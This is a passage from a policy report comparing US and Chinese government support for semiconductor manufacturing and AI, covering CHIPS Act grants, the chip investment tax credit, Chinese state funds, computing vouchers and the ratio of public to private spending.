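| Twelve others | $1.7 billion | None | Packaging, materials, equipment and specialised chips |

Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung account for 83% of the grants. TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix together account for 38%. China's Big Fund mostly buys stakes in Chinese companies, whereas the United States has paid the world's leading manufacturers to build on its territory. This brings in know-how that American firms lack, since TSMC is ahead of Intel in making chips for other companies. However, the foreign owners keep the profits and much of the engineering.

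In June 2026, twelve companies with preliminary terms still had no final award. Each had waited more than a year, whereas all 19 companies with final awards had gone from preliminary terms to a contract in less than a year. The chipmaker Microchip had been waiting since January 2024. Bosch and Powerex won final awards by mid-July. The other ten had preliminary terms worth about $1.3 billion, more than half of it for Wolfspeed. The amount is small compared with the awards to Intel or TSMC, but several of these firms make older or specialised chips that the car and defence industries need.

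Counting Bosch and Powerex, Commerce had by then awarded $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, or 89% of the money available. The other three newcomers, USA Rare Earth, Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements, produce metals or magnets. They also gave the government shares in return (see the later section on this practice).

### The Pentagon's share

In 2024 Congress told Commerce to put $3.5 billion of the $39 billion into Secure Enclave, which left $35.5 billion for these awards. The Defense Department oversees this programme, which is meant to give the armed forces and intelligence agencies a secure supply of leading-edge chips. Intel said in August 2025 that its award from the programme was $3.2 billion. Adding its $7.9 billion for commercial fabs brings Intel's grants to about $11 billion, well above TSMC's.

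Defence also shaped the ordinary awards. Some companies promised the Pentagon priority access to their technology. One of them already sold the Pentagon chips at a fixed mark-up over the cost of making each chip, so Commerce negotiated terms to ensure that any savings from a more efficient factory would lower the price. That company's grant may therefore save the government some money on later purchases.

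### The chip investment credit

A company can claim the chip investment credit without persuading the government that its factory is worth building. The credit is a percentage of the cost of the qualifying buildings and machines that the company put into use during the year. The rate was originally 25%, but in 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for property put into use after the end of that year.

The Internal Revenue Service's final regulations, *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024), let a company claim the credit for any building or machine that is integral to making chips or chipmaking equipment. Making wafers and packaging chips qualify. Offices, administrative space and any work done before 10 August 2022, the day after the CHIPS Act became law, do not. More than half of the plant's potential output must be chips or chip equipment, according to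 The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs. offer many taxpayer-friendly provisions*.

The credit is refundable, so even a new fab with no profits can collect the full amount. The company elects to treat the credit as tax it has already paid, and the IRS refunds whatever exceeds the company's tax bill. This helps when a fab has spent most of its capital but sold few chips. A Chinese chipmaker's tax holiday, by contrast, starts only in its first profitable year.

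A company can choose to claim the tax credit before the fab opens, on money it spends during construction, within limits that reflect how much of the work is done. This matters for machines that take a long time to build, because some suppliers ask for as much as 90% of the price in the year of the order.

To qualify for the credit, a company has to begin construction by the end of 2026. It can meet this deadline by doing significant physical work or by spending 5% of the total cost, as long as it then keeps the project going. If it substantially expands chipmaking in China or another country of concern within ten years, it has to repay the whole credit, unless the expansion falls under an exception for some older chips.

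Chip design does not qualify for the tax credit, and neither do most materials, such as polysilicon, the purified silicon from which companies make wafers. Firms that make only such materials have to rely on grants instead. Hemlock Semiconductor, for example, won $325 million for a polysilicon plant in Michigan. The trade group SEMI wants Congress to expand the credit to cover both materials and design, according to Leddy in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*.

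The 2025 increase is harder to defend than the credit itself. The higher rate depends on when a company puts property into use, so it also covers fabs that were already under construction when Congress raised it. A company that installed $10 billion of machines in December 2025 would earn $2.5 billion, while one that installed the same machines a month later would earn $3.5 billion. The extra $1 billion could not have influenced a decision to build made years earlier. TSMC finished its first Arizona fab in June 2025 and presumably earned the lower rate on most of it, so the increase in effect gave more money to companies that built more slowly.

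Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and wants Congress to let it expire. The link is indirect, because the credit pays for chip factories and not for the buildings that house the chips. But demand from data centres is so strong that some fabs would probably be profitable without the credit, and in those cases it only adds to their owners' profits.

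### How much could Samsung receive?

Samsung planned to spend about $37 billion on its fabs in Taylor and Austin, Texas. Its grant of about $4.7 billion covers 12.8% of that, which is within Commerce's usual range. Adding the tax credit makes the federal share much larger, and the total is simple to calculate if all $37 billion qualifies.

| | Credit at 25% | Credit at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
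| Credit on $37 billion | $9.3 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Total | $14.0 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Share of planned cost | 38% | 48% |

At the higher rate, federal taxpayers would cover nearly half the cost, and the credit would be worth almost three times as much as the grant.

The 48% is an upper limit. Land, offices and the $45 million of the grant for training workers do not qualify for the tax credit. Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, so it may have done some work before the CHIPS Act passed, which would not qualify either. Its research building in Taylor counts only if Samsung uses it in connection with manufacturing. Anything Samsung put into use before 2026 gets a 25% credit, though delays at Taylor have probably moved much of the project into the 35% period.

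The grant does not reduce Samsung's tax credit. The IRS announced in November 2024 that spending covered by a CHIPS grant can still count towards the credit, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Clarifies Tax Treatment of CHIPS Award Recipients*. Samsung can therefore claim the credit on the $4.7 billion of its costs that Commerce covers. If that money were excluded, the credit would be 35% of $32.3 billion, or $11.3 billion, which is $1.7 billion less than in the table.

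Taxes reduce the value of this support. CHIPS grants are generally taxable income, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The credit also reduces the cost that a company can deduct from its profits over time, according to the accounting firm Crowe. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, Samsung would owe about $1 billion on the grant and lose deductions worth about $2.7 billion. That leaves about $14 billion in support, or 38% of the planned cost, if Samsung earns enough in the United States to pay that much tax.

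The Commerce Department knew that companies would combine its grants with the tax credit, so it meant each grant to cover only what a company still needed after the expected credit. It calculated Samsung's grant in 2024, when the credit was 25%. Congress then raised the credit, adding up to $3.7 billion for Samsung, and Commerce did not publicly reduce the grant to match.

### Research money

The argument from spillovers is strongest for research, because other firms can use much of what one laboratory learns. Yet Commerce has spent the least on research. GAO found that by mid-2026 the department had spent $507 million, or about 5%, of the $11 billion that Congress provided for it.

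Under President Biden, the Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a new nonprofit organisation that was to run a National Semiconductor Technology Center. Companies and universities would share equipment there that few of them could afford alone, and about 200 had registered. Natcast planned a centre in New York for research on extreme ultraviolet lithography and a facility in Arizona where members could test new materials and devices before full-scale production.

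The Trump administration cancelled Natcast's award in August 2025, after the Justice Department reversed its earlier advice and concluded that Commerce had needed specific permission from Congress to create the corporation. Natcast closed the next month, after $64 million was spent on leases and other closing costs. Commerce also ended a $285 million award for an institute that was to develop computer simulations of chip factories. In all, it cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning were lost when the approach to the technology centre changed.

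Commerce now intends to run the centre itself and has begun putting the research money into individual companies, usually in exchange for shares. By mid-July 2026 it had awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials, $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that can survive harsh conditions, and $150 million to xLight for a new light source for lithography machines. A successful investment would earn the government a profit, which a shared laboratory could not. But a company has an incentive to keep its discoveries to itself, so the spillovers that justified the spending are likely to be smaller.

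One part of the original plan that has survived is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's own research. The institute, a Commerce agency, started 65 projects, many on how to measure ever smaller and more complicated chips. By December 2025 it had spent $347 million on them, more than two-thirds of all the research money Commerce has used.

### What states and cities add

State and local governments offer chipmakers their own grants, loans and tax breaks, and often help with roads, water and training. The Commerce Department counted this help when it estimated how much funding a company still needed, so state support can replace some federal money instead of adding to it.

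Arizona, New York and Texas account for nearly three-quarters of the money, including loans, that the Commerce Department had awarded by July 2025. Half of the 40 projects are in those three states.

New York's offer to Micron shows that a state can be a major funder of chip plants alongside the federal government. In October 2022 the state promised the company up to $5.5 billion in tax credits over at least 20 years for a group of fabs in Clay, near Syracuse. The Commerce Department later awarded $3.4 billion for the first two fabs. The state's figure covers more fabs and a much longer period, so the two amounts are not directly comparable. The state has also put $200 million into a network of centres that train workers for advanced manufacturing, the Congressional Research Service reports, and the county has helped to improve the infrastructure around the site.

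Local governments also have to deal with residents' objections to plants. The chip packager Amkor moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona, partly because residents feared that industrial chemicals would get into the water supply, according to a trade-press report cited by the Congressional Research Service. The city then approved the new location.

American states bid against one another for fabs, much as Chinese cities do. The American competition probably wastes less capital, because states usually compete for an established company that needs only one site, while several Chinese cities may each pay to build up a similar company of their own. But the bidding still costs taxpayers money when the company would have built somewhere in the United States anyway.

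## How does each government support AI?

Most of the public money described so far supports AI indirectly by paying for factories that make its chips. Both governments also support the companies that build and use AI models, and their methods differ even more. Chinese officials invest in AI companies, pay part of their computing bills and push the rest of the economy to adopt their products. American officials leave most of the spending to private companies, but they fund some research, buy AI for the government, offer tax breaks and try to speed up construction.

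### China's push to get AI into use

China's main AI policy, the AI Plus plan that the State Council issued in August 2025, concerns adoption more than invention. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026), an essay in the US policy quarterly American Affairs, reports that the plan covers six areas, including science, industry and public administration, and aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These percentages are hard to check because a factory that drafts emails with a chatbot and one that runs its assembly line with AI could both count as users. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put AI use at just over 30% of larger manufacturers in 2025, according to Caixin's *MIIT: 60-Billion-Yuan National AI Fund Has Backed a Group of Projects* (2026), so industry is far from the 2027 target if the ministry counts the same way then.

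In January 2026 the ministry and other agencies added targets for manufacturing. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose industrial models in use in factories, 1,000 industrial AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel, cars and pharmaceuticals. American Affairs treats these numbers as a guide to Beijing's priorities, not as quotas, since local officials work out the details.

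The state can also create demand. Boullenois and colleagues think this is the largest change in Chinese policy towards new technologies. Beijing used to support them mainly through research, but now it also has government offices and state-owned companies buy the products in volume.

China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, both buys from AI companies and invests in them. It set up a 26 billion yuan fund in 2022, and about 43 of the fund's 58 investments are in AI, quantum computing or robotics, according to Sina's *AI Project Investment Statistics for Three State Funds* (2026), a tally from company registrations and press reports. In April 2025 China Mobile grouped 21 of these companies into what it calls a joint AI fleet, to supply computing power, models and applications. One quantum-computing firm, Huguang, was already selling to China Mobile's cloud business when the fund invested,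 and the two now develop products together. A young company gains a shareholder and a large first customer, but China Mobile has less reason to switch to a better product from a company it hasn't invested in.

### The national AI fund and its neighbours

Almost all the money in the Chinese central government's dedicated AI fund came from its chip fund, known as the Big Fund. The industry ministry and the Finance Ministry set up the AI fund in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan ($9 billion) and a life of 13 years. The Big Fund's third phase supplied 60 billion yuan of that, so adding the two funds together would count that money twice. American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get national capital.

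In October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, told reporters that the fund had invested in a group of high-quality projects, which he didn't name. Sina counted about 16, with disclosed investments of about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund after 21 months. The true total is probably higher, because the size of several stakes is not public.

Caixin lists three investments in companies that build large AI models. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025. It also joined a funding round at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, a video-generation business owned by the short-video company Kuaishou.

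The national fund holds 0.28% of DeepSeek, which investors valued at 350 billion yuan. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in all (Dina, 2026, *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*), so the fund supplied about 2% of the round. DeepSeek would surely have found that money elsewhere. The stake may still be useful to it as a sign of official approval, but it is weak evidence that the state is financing China's best-known AI company.

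The China Internet Investment Fund, an older fund set up by the internet regulator and the Finance Ministry in 2017, has been more active with less money. It planned to raise 100 billion yuan and has received 30.1 billion. It has invested in 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI. Of the 100, 36 have listed on a stock exchange. The fund backed the speech-recognition firm Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list in Hong Kong, about as long as a typical local guidance fund lasts.

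Beijing has since created a much longer-term fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, with a stated life of 20 years. It announced the fund in March 2025 and launched it that December. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gives the fund's size as $138 billion and describes robots and other "embodied" AI as a key target. That figure corresponds to the trillion yuan that Beijing hopes to raise in total from central and local governments and private investors, for many technologies besides AI. Chinese guidance funds as a group have put only about half of their commitments into companies, so the $138 billion is better read as a goal than as expected spending.

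### Computing time, data centres and electricity

Training an AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and most young companies rent it. Chinese cities pay part of the rent through computing vouchers. China's central planning agency encouraged these vouchers in December 2023, and Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu and several provinces now issue them.

| City | Share of computing costs the city pays |
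|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% on Chinese chips, 30% on foreign chips |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60% |
| Shanghai | Up to 80% of the cost of training a model |

A start-up that rents 2 million yuan of computing in Beijing would get 800,000 yuan back if the data centre uses Chinese chips and 600,000 if it uses Nvidia's. Most of these computing vouchers are worth no more than $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. These sums matter to a company of twenty people but would be negligible for one training a leading model.

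Vouchers have an advantage over government shareholdings because the city doesn't have to guess which company will succeed. The company still pays a good part of the bill, so it has a reason not to waste the computing. But chips are scarce in China, and if data centres are already full, a voucher helps one customer outbid another and some of the money goes towards higher rents for computing.

China's central government has tried to ease the shortage of cheap computing by deciding where data centres should go. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, launched in 2022, planners chose eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, many of them in inland provinces with cheap power and spare land. A company in Shanghai, for example, can train its model on machines in Inner Mongolia. Distance matters little for training, which can run for weeks without anyone waiting for an answer, but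 it matters more for a chatbot that has to reply at once.

Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the southwest, has benefited from this. It has no leading AI company, but it has hydroelectric power and a mild climate that lowers cooling costs. In the development zone that holds more than 26 of its large data centres, the local power company built five substations and 130 dedicated lines. Good planning of land and electricity has not made up for a lack of chips, however. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou's entire AI capacity equals about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, roughly a quarter of what the American company xAI has at one site in Memphis.

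Local governments also use electricity prices to steer data centres towards Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that run on Chinese processors, but not for those using foreign ones. The discount offsets the extra electricity that Chinese chips need to do the same work. If a Chinese chip uses 40% more, halving the price brings its power bill down to 70% of the foreign chip's (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). The discount benefits data-centre owners and helps Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI processors, win customers before its chips match Nvidia's efficiency.

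### How cities compete for AI companies

Cities choose most of these benefits themselves, partly to compete with other cities. Officials win promotion by delivering visible results, such as an AI company with a famous founder, in industries that Beijing favours, and they have only a few years in each post to do it.

Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, has been among the most generous cities. Besides its vouchers, it pays companies 1 million yuan for releasing a model that anyone can download and adapt, and 5 million yuan for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. It is also developing a state fund of about $13 billion for everything from chips to applications. In October 2026, the AI company 01.AI received hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

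Less prominent cities and individual city districts do the same on a smaller scale. In one week in September 2026, *National Business Daily* reported a 1 billion yuan AI fund in Shenyang, an old industrial city in the northeast, and a fund for AI, robots and advanced equipment in one district of Shenzhen. The Shenzhen fund has raised 600 million yuan of its 2 billion yuan target and will run for ten years. Other places offer founders free offices and loan guarantees.

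In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained about the results, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. For the country as a whole, a subsidy achieves something if it lets a company train a model it couldn't otherwise afford, but nothing if it only moves the company from Beijing to Hangzhou. Most of these schemes do a bit of both. The American Affairs essay is fairly optimistic because provinces such as Guizhou have found roles that suit them, but it finds that they did so mostly because of their rivers, land and existing industries, without instructions from Beijing. Provinces without such advantages still have a strong incentive to copy Hangzhou.

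### How much start-up money comes from the state?

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist* (Chen, 2026) reports these figures from Zerone, a Chinese data company. Private equity here means funds that buy shares in companies not yet on a stock exchange, including venture capital for start-ups. Foreign investors and wealthy Chinese families have pulled back, so the state's share would have risen even if the state had not contributed more.

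The 90% figure covers all industries, not only AI. It measures money promised to funds rather than money start-ups receive, and "state-affiliated" includes state-owned companies as well as governments. Popular AI companies can also raise money from technology groups such as Alibaba and Tencent or by listing in Hong Kong. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($45 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The state probably matters most to little-known start-ups, which depend on funds that now get nearly all their money from it.

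### What Washington pays for

The United States has no national voucher for computing and no counterpart to AI Plus. American Affairs suggests that the closest thing to China's contest between provinces is the Regional Innovation Engines programme, in which regions compete for federal science grants, and that Congress spread the money too thinly for the programme to work.

Research funding is the oldest form of federal support for AI. Civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI research, according to federal budget documents for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Meta spends about that much on buildings and equipment in little more than a week. In 2021, a commission Congress created to study AI and national security recommended raising civilian AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress has not come close to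 that amount, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting science agencies' budgets.

University researchers feel the gap most in computing. Chan describes federal help as fragmented, with programmes such as the National Science Foundation's ACCESS giving researchers time on shared machines. He also notes that private companies now publish less of their best work. The spillover argument suggests that public money should do the most good in university research, since universities have good reason to publish what they learn and no product to protect.

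The Trump administration's main effort to support AI is the Genesis Mission, which the president created by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models so that researchers can work faster in fields such as energy and materials. The department announced about $320 million for the mission the following month. The president can direct how an agency uses its money, but only Congress can provide more, so the mission's size depends on each year's appropriations.

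The US military buys AI, as it bought early chips. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million depending on how much work it orders. Military orders gave the chip industry its first market in the early 1960s, when it had few private customers. AI companies already have more than a billion users, so four contracts of this size can't be as important to them.

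### Land, permits and taxes

American AI companies worry more about getting power and permission to build than about money. Data centres in the United States are on course to use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 9% of the national total and more than twice what they used in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Chan cites. Permits, environmental reviews and the queue for a grid connection can take a decade in the worst cases, and some developers have built their own power plants instead. China, which added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone, has less trouble connecting new sites.

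In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to open federal land to them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Private developers are to pay for the construction. If they also pay a market rent, the government gives up very little, and the developers benefit by saving time. Saving a year may be worth more than a grant to a company that expects its processors to be out of date in a few years.

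Stargate is a private project, although President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. None of that was federal money. The pledge comes to as much as $125 billion a year, about 40 times the federal government's civilian AI research budget, so counting it as public spending would overstate Washington's support for AI.

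Tax relief costs the government revenue, though less than its critics sometimes imply. In *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment in the first year. A company that buys $10 billion of servers can deduct all $10 billion that year, which saves $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Without the rule, it would save the same amount, but later. Compared with spreading the deductions evenly over five years, getting them early would be worth about $190 million at a 5% annual interest rate, or 2% of the price of the servers. The rule also applies to equipment in most other industries, so it barely counts as industrial policy under the definition used by Juhász and colleagues.

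Congress has been more generous to rural areas, where data centres could qualify for large federal tax benefits from 2027 under the 2025 tax law, though some big technology companies do not seem keen to use them (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Rural Data Centers Are in for a Big Federal Tax Break*, 2026). Their reluctance may be political. Voters in many places have turned against data centres, and by October 2026 members of Congress were questioning credits for Meta's data centres (Wu, *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, 2026).

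States give up more tax revenue on each server than the federal government does. Many exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which at a 6% rate would be $600 million on a $10 billion purchase. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, lost more than $900 million to its exemption in fiscal 2023, according to the state legislature's auditors. Unlike early deductions, which delay tax, these exemptions remove it permanently.

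Michel (2026) argues in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* that exempting business purchases from sales tax corrects a flaw in the tax system. Economists broadly agree with the principle, because taxing a company's equipment and then its product taxes the same thing twice. But Michel's argument is about exemptions that any business can use. A state that exempts data centre servers but still taxes bakery machines favours one activity over another, which is a subsidy in the ordinary sense.

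### The private money

Five American companies expect to spend as much as $828 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Up to $88 billion |
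| Total | Up to $828 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI or in the United States. Amazon also builds warehouses, SpaceX also builds rockets, and all five companies have operations abroad. But most of the recent growth is for AI. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Between January and October, those four raised their spending plans for the year by about $80 billion, more than the whole $50 billion CHIPS fund.

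Chinese technology companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. A widely repeated estimate from BMI, a research arm of the Fitch ratings group, puts American private investment in AI at about 23 times mainland China's. ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026) repeats the estimate without explaining what it covers. Chinese AI companies raised $45 billion in six months, and 23 times that would be over a trillion dollars, so the estimate probably leaves out some of the Chinese money or describes an earlier period.

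Private funding is also unsteady. Four of the five American companies, all but Microsoft, spent more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors had begun to doubt that the spending would pay off. The American AI build-out could therefore stop for reasons unrelated to Congress.

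No published figure gives the ratio of public to private money in each country on the same basis. These comparisons show the rough scale.

| Country | Public money | Private money | Public to private |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Civilian federal AI research, about $3 billion a year | Capital spending of five companies, up to $828 billion in 2026 | About 1 to 275 |
| China | National AI fund, about $0.7 billion a year if spread over its 13 years | Alibaba's AI plan, about $18 billion a year | About 1 to 26 |
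| China | State-affiliated commitments to private-equity funds in all industries, 2025 | All other commitments | More than 9 to 1 |

Tax breaks substantially raise the American ratio of public support to private spending, but it remains small. If states waived a 6% sales tax on $500 billion of equipment, which is a high guess, they would forgo $30 billion. That is ten times the federal research money, but the two together would be only about 4% of private spending. The two Chinese ratios differ because they cover different parts of the industry. Alibaba pays for its data centres out of its profits, while a start-up that needs venture capital will probably get it from a state-backed investor.

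The 9 to 1 ratio for China also overstates how much the state gives away. A fund that buys shares can sell them later, so the cost to the public is only how much less the fund earns than an ordinary investor would. Cities can't recover what they spend on vouchers and power discounts, but they rarely publish the totals, so any single ratio for China would be a guess.

### Is the chip credit a data-centre subsidy?

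The largest American subsidy with any connection to AI is the chip investment credit, which pays 35% of the cost of a chip factory. Michel argued in November 2026 that letting it expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres. The legal part of this claim is easy to settle, unlike the economic part.

The credit covers only property that is integral to making chips or chipmaking equipment. Here is how that rule applies to what AI companies and their suppliers buy.

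| Purchase | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| Lithography machine for a fab that makes AI processors | Yes |
| Factory building where those processors are made | Yes |
| Plant that packages high-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| AI processors bought by a data-centre owner | No, because they are a fab's product and not part of a fab |
| Data-centre building and its cooling system | No |
| Factory that assembles servers | No, because it makes computers and not chips |
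| Transformers for the electricity grid | No |

OpenAI evidently reads the law the same way, because it has asked for the credit to be extended to AI data centres, server makers and grid components such as transformers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that the company asked the administration in the autumn of 2025 to work with Congress on the change.

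The credit could still make data centres cheaper by making chips cheaper, but only if both the foundry and the chip designer pass on some of the saving. Suppose the credit saves a foundry $100 on a batch of processors. If the foundry passes half of that on to the designer, and the designer passes on half of what it gets, the data-centre owner saves $25. In 2026 the owner's actual share is probably lower, because customers are competing for processors and neither seller needs to cut its price. Taiwan also still has far more capacity for advanced logic chips than the United States, and fabs in Taiwan get no credit.

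The effect could be larger over ten years. If the credit leads companies to build fabs that they wouldn't have built otherwise, the supply of chips will grow and prices will fall for all buyers, including data-centre owners, carmakers and the Pentagon. Congress intended this result. The credit therefore subsidises data centres only indirectly, by lowering the price of the chips they use.

Michel's stronger objection is that the credit favours one industry. This objection also lets him oppose the credit and defend sales-tax exemptions without contradicting himself. But ending the credit would be a poor way to stop subsidising data centres. It would raise costs for Texas Instruments, whose mature chips go into cars and factory equipment, and leave the state exemptions for servers unchanged.

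## Which government spends more?

The most quoted comparison of chip spending puts China at $142 billion and the United States at $39 billion, but it leaves out the American chip investment credit. Adding the credit and the rest of the CHIPS money brings the totals much closer and, on generous assumptions, makes them equal. Adding China's cheap loans, tax holidays and discounted land widens the gap again. China very probably gives its chip industry more public support than the United States does, especially relative to the industry's sales, but the size of the gap depends on which kinds of support an analyst counts.

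### Where the two figures come from

Both figures come from a 2024 chart that Varadarajan and colleagues compiled for the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. It lists the main incentives that six economies offer chipmakers. China's total consists entirely of state investment funds.

| Chinese fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase one | $20 billion |
| Big Fund, phase two | $32 billion |
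| Big Fund, phase three | $40 billion |
| At least 15 provincial and city funds | About $50 billion |
| Total | About $142 billion |

These figures count money the funds raised or hoped to raise, not money they spent. The $40 billion was a forecast for phase three, which raised about $47.5 billion. About a sixth of that has since gone into the national AI fund. If the local chip funds resemble Chinese guidance funds in general, only about half of their $50 billion has reached companies.

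The chart's $39 billion for the United States is the CHIPS Act's money for factories. The chart also lists the 25% tax credit but gives no dollar value for it, and $13.2 billion for research and training appears in a footnote. The totals for South Korea ($55 billion) and Taiwan ($16 billion), however, consist of tax incentives. The chart therefore compares Chinese share purchases with American grants and Korean tax breaks. That is reasonable in a survey of each government's main instrument but a poor basis for ranking their spending.

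The chart also counts local money in China but not in the United States. The same study describes state programmes in Texas, Oregon, Arizona and Colorado worth a total of about $1.7 billion, and New York's tax credits for Micron are worth up to $5.5 billion. Adding these would raise the American total by up to about $7 billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies that want more American subsidies, so a large Chinese number and a small American one suit its members.

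Other writers dropped the numbers' qualifications when they copied them. In March 2026 Kennedy, of the Washington research institute CSIS, reprinted them under the heading of industrial policy spending from 2014 to 2023. He also wrote that the Big Fund had invested over $140 billion, although more than a third of that sum belongs to local funds. The Chinese total includes the Big Fund's third phase, which began in 2024, after the period in Kennedy's heading. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* then calculated the ratio and wrongly said that the total leaves out that phase.

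The Chinese funds had raised about $102 billion by the end of 2023, excluding phase three. The Commerce Department had paid chipmakers almost nothing by then, because it signed nearly all of its first CHIPS contracts after the November 2024 election. The ratio of actual Chinese to American spending in those years would be enormous, mainly because the American programme had only just started.

### What the tax credit adds

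The simplest correction is to count the whole $50 billion CHIPS for America Fund, including its research money, which cuts the ratio of Chinese to American spending from 3.6 to about 2.8. This slightly understates China's relative spending, because the $142 billion excludes its spending on chip research.

The tax credit makes a much larger difference, but its cost is uncertain because Congress did not cap the total. To close the remaining gap of $92 billion at the 35% rate, companies would have to put about $263 billion of qualifying buildings and machines into use (0.35 × 263 ≈ 92). That amount is large but plausible. Varadarajan and colleagues counted over $350 billion of announced American investment in chips, equipment and materials between 2020 and early 2024, though some of it will never happen and some, such as land and most materials plants, does not qualify.

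Official estimates have been lower. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion through 2031, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*. The Joint Economic Committee's *Putting Innovation at the Center of Pro-Growth Tax Policy* (2026) reports a March 2025 estimate by researchers at the Peterson Institute for International Economics that the cost could exceed $73 billion if investment continued at its recent pace. At the 25% rate then in force, $73 billion implies about $292 billion of qualifying investment, more than enough to close the gap.

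The latest official estimate, in the US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* (published in December 2025), accounts for the higher rate and puts the cost at about $40.8 billion for fiscal 2026 to 2035. That includes $23.1 billion in credits that companies will use to reduce their tax bills and $17.7 billion in cash that the government will pay to companies that owe too little tax to use the credit. The cash payments, more than 40% of the total, appear in a separate table.

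The credit's annual cost peaks at $11 billion in fiscal 2028 and nearly disappears by 2031, because only plants under construction by the end of 2026 qualify. After that, the Treasury expects to gain a little revenue, probably because companies have smaller costs left to deduct after claiming the credit.

The Treasury's estimate appears to be too low. It put cash payments in fiscal 2025 at $620 million, but the government paid $2.24 billion, according to the US Treasury's *Mandatory Outlays for the 2027 President's Budget*. That document also forecasts $3.7 billion of cash payments for fiscal 2026, about twice the figure in the December tables. At the 35% rate, $40.8 billion corresponds to only about $117 billion of investment, and Samsung's Texas plans alone come to $37 billion.

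Here is how the ratio changes as the American total grows and the Chinese total stays at $142 billion.

| What the American total includes | American total | China's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Factory money only | $39 billion | 3.6 |
| The whole CHIPS fund | $50 billion | 2.8 |
| The fund and the credit, at the Treasury's estimate | $91 billion | 1.6 |
| The fund and the credit, at the Peterson researchers' estimate | $123 billion | 1.2 |
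| The fund and a 35% credit on $263 billion | $142 billion | 1.0 |

The lower rows cover different periods. Chinese governments raised their $142 billion between 2014 and 2024, though phase three of the Big Fund has a planned life of 15 years and will invest well into the 2030s. Congress provided the American grants for fiscal 2022 to 2026, but companies will collect some of them as late as 2033, and most of the credit's cost is still to come. The Chinese funds raised about $13 billion a year over 11 years, while the American total of $91 billion averages about $9 billion a year over fiscal 2022 to 2031. On these measures, the Chinese effort started eight years earlier and was somewhat larger per year on average.

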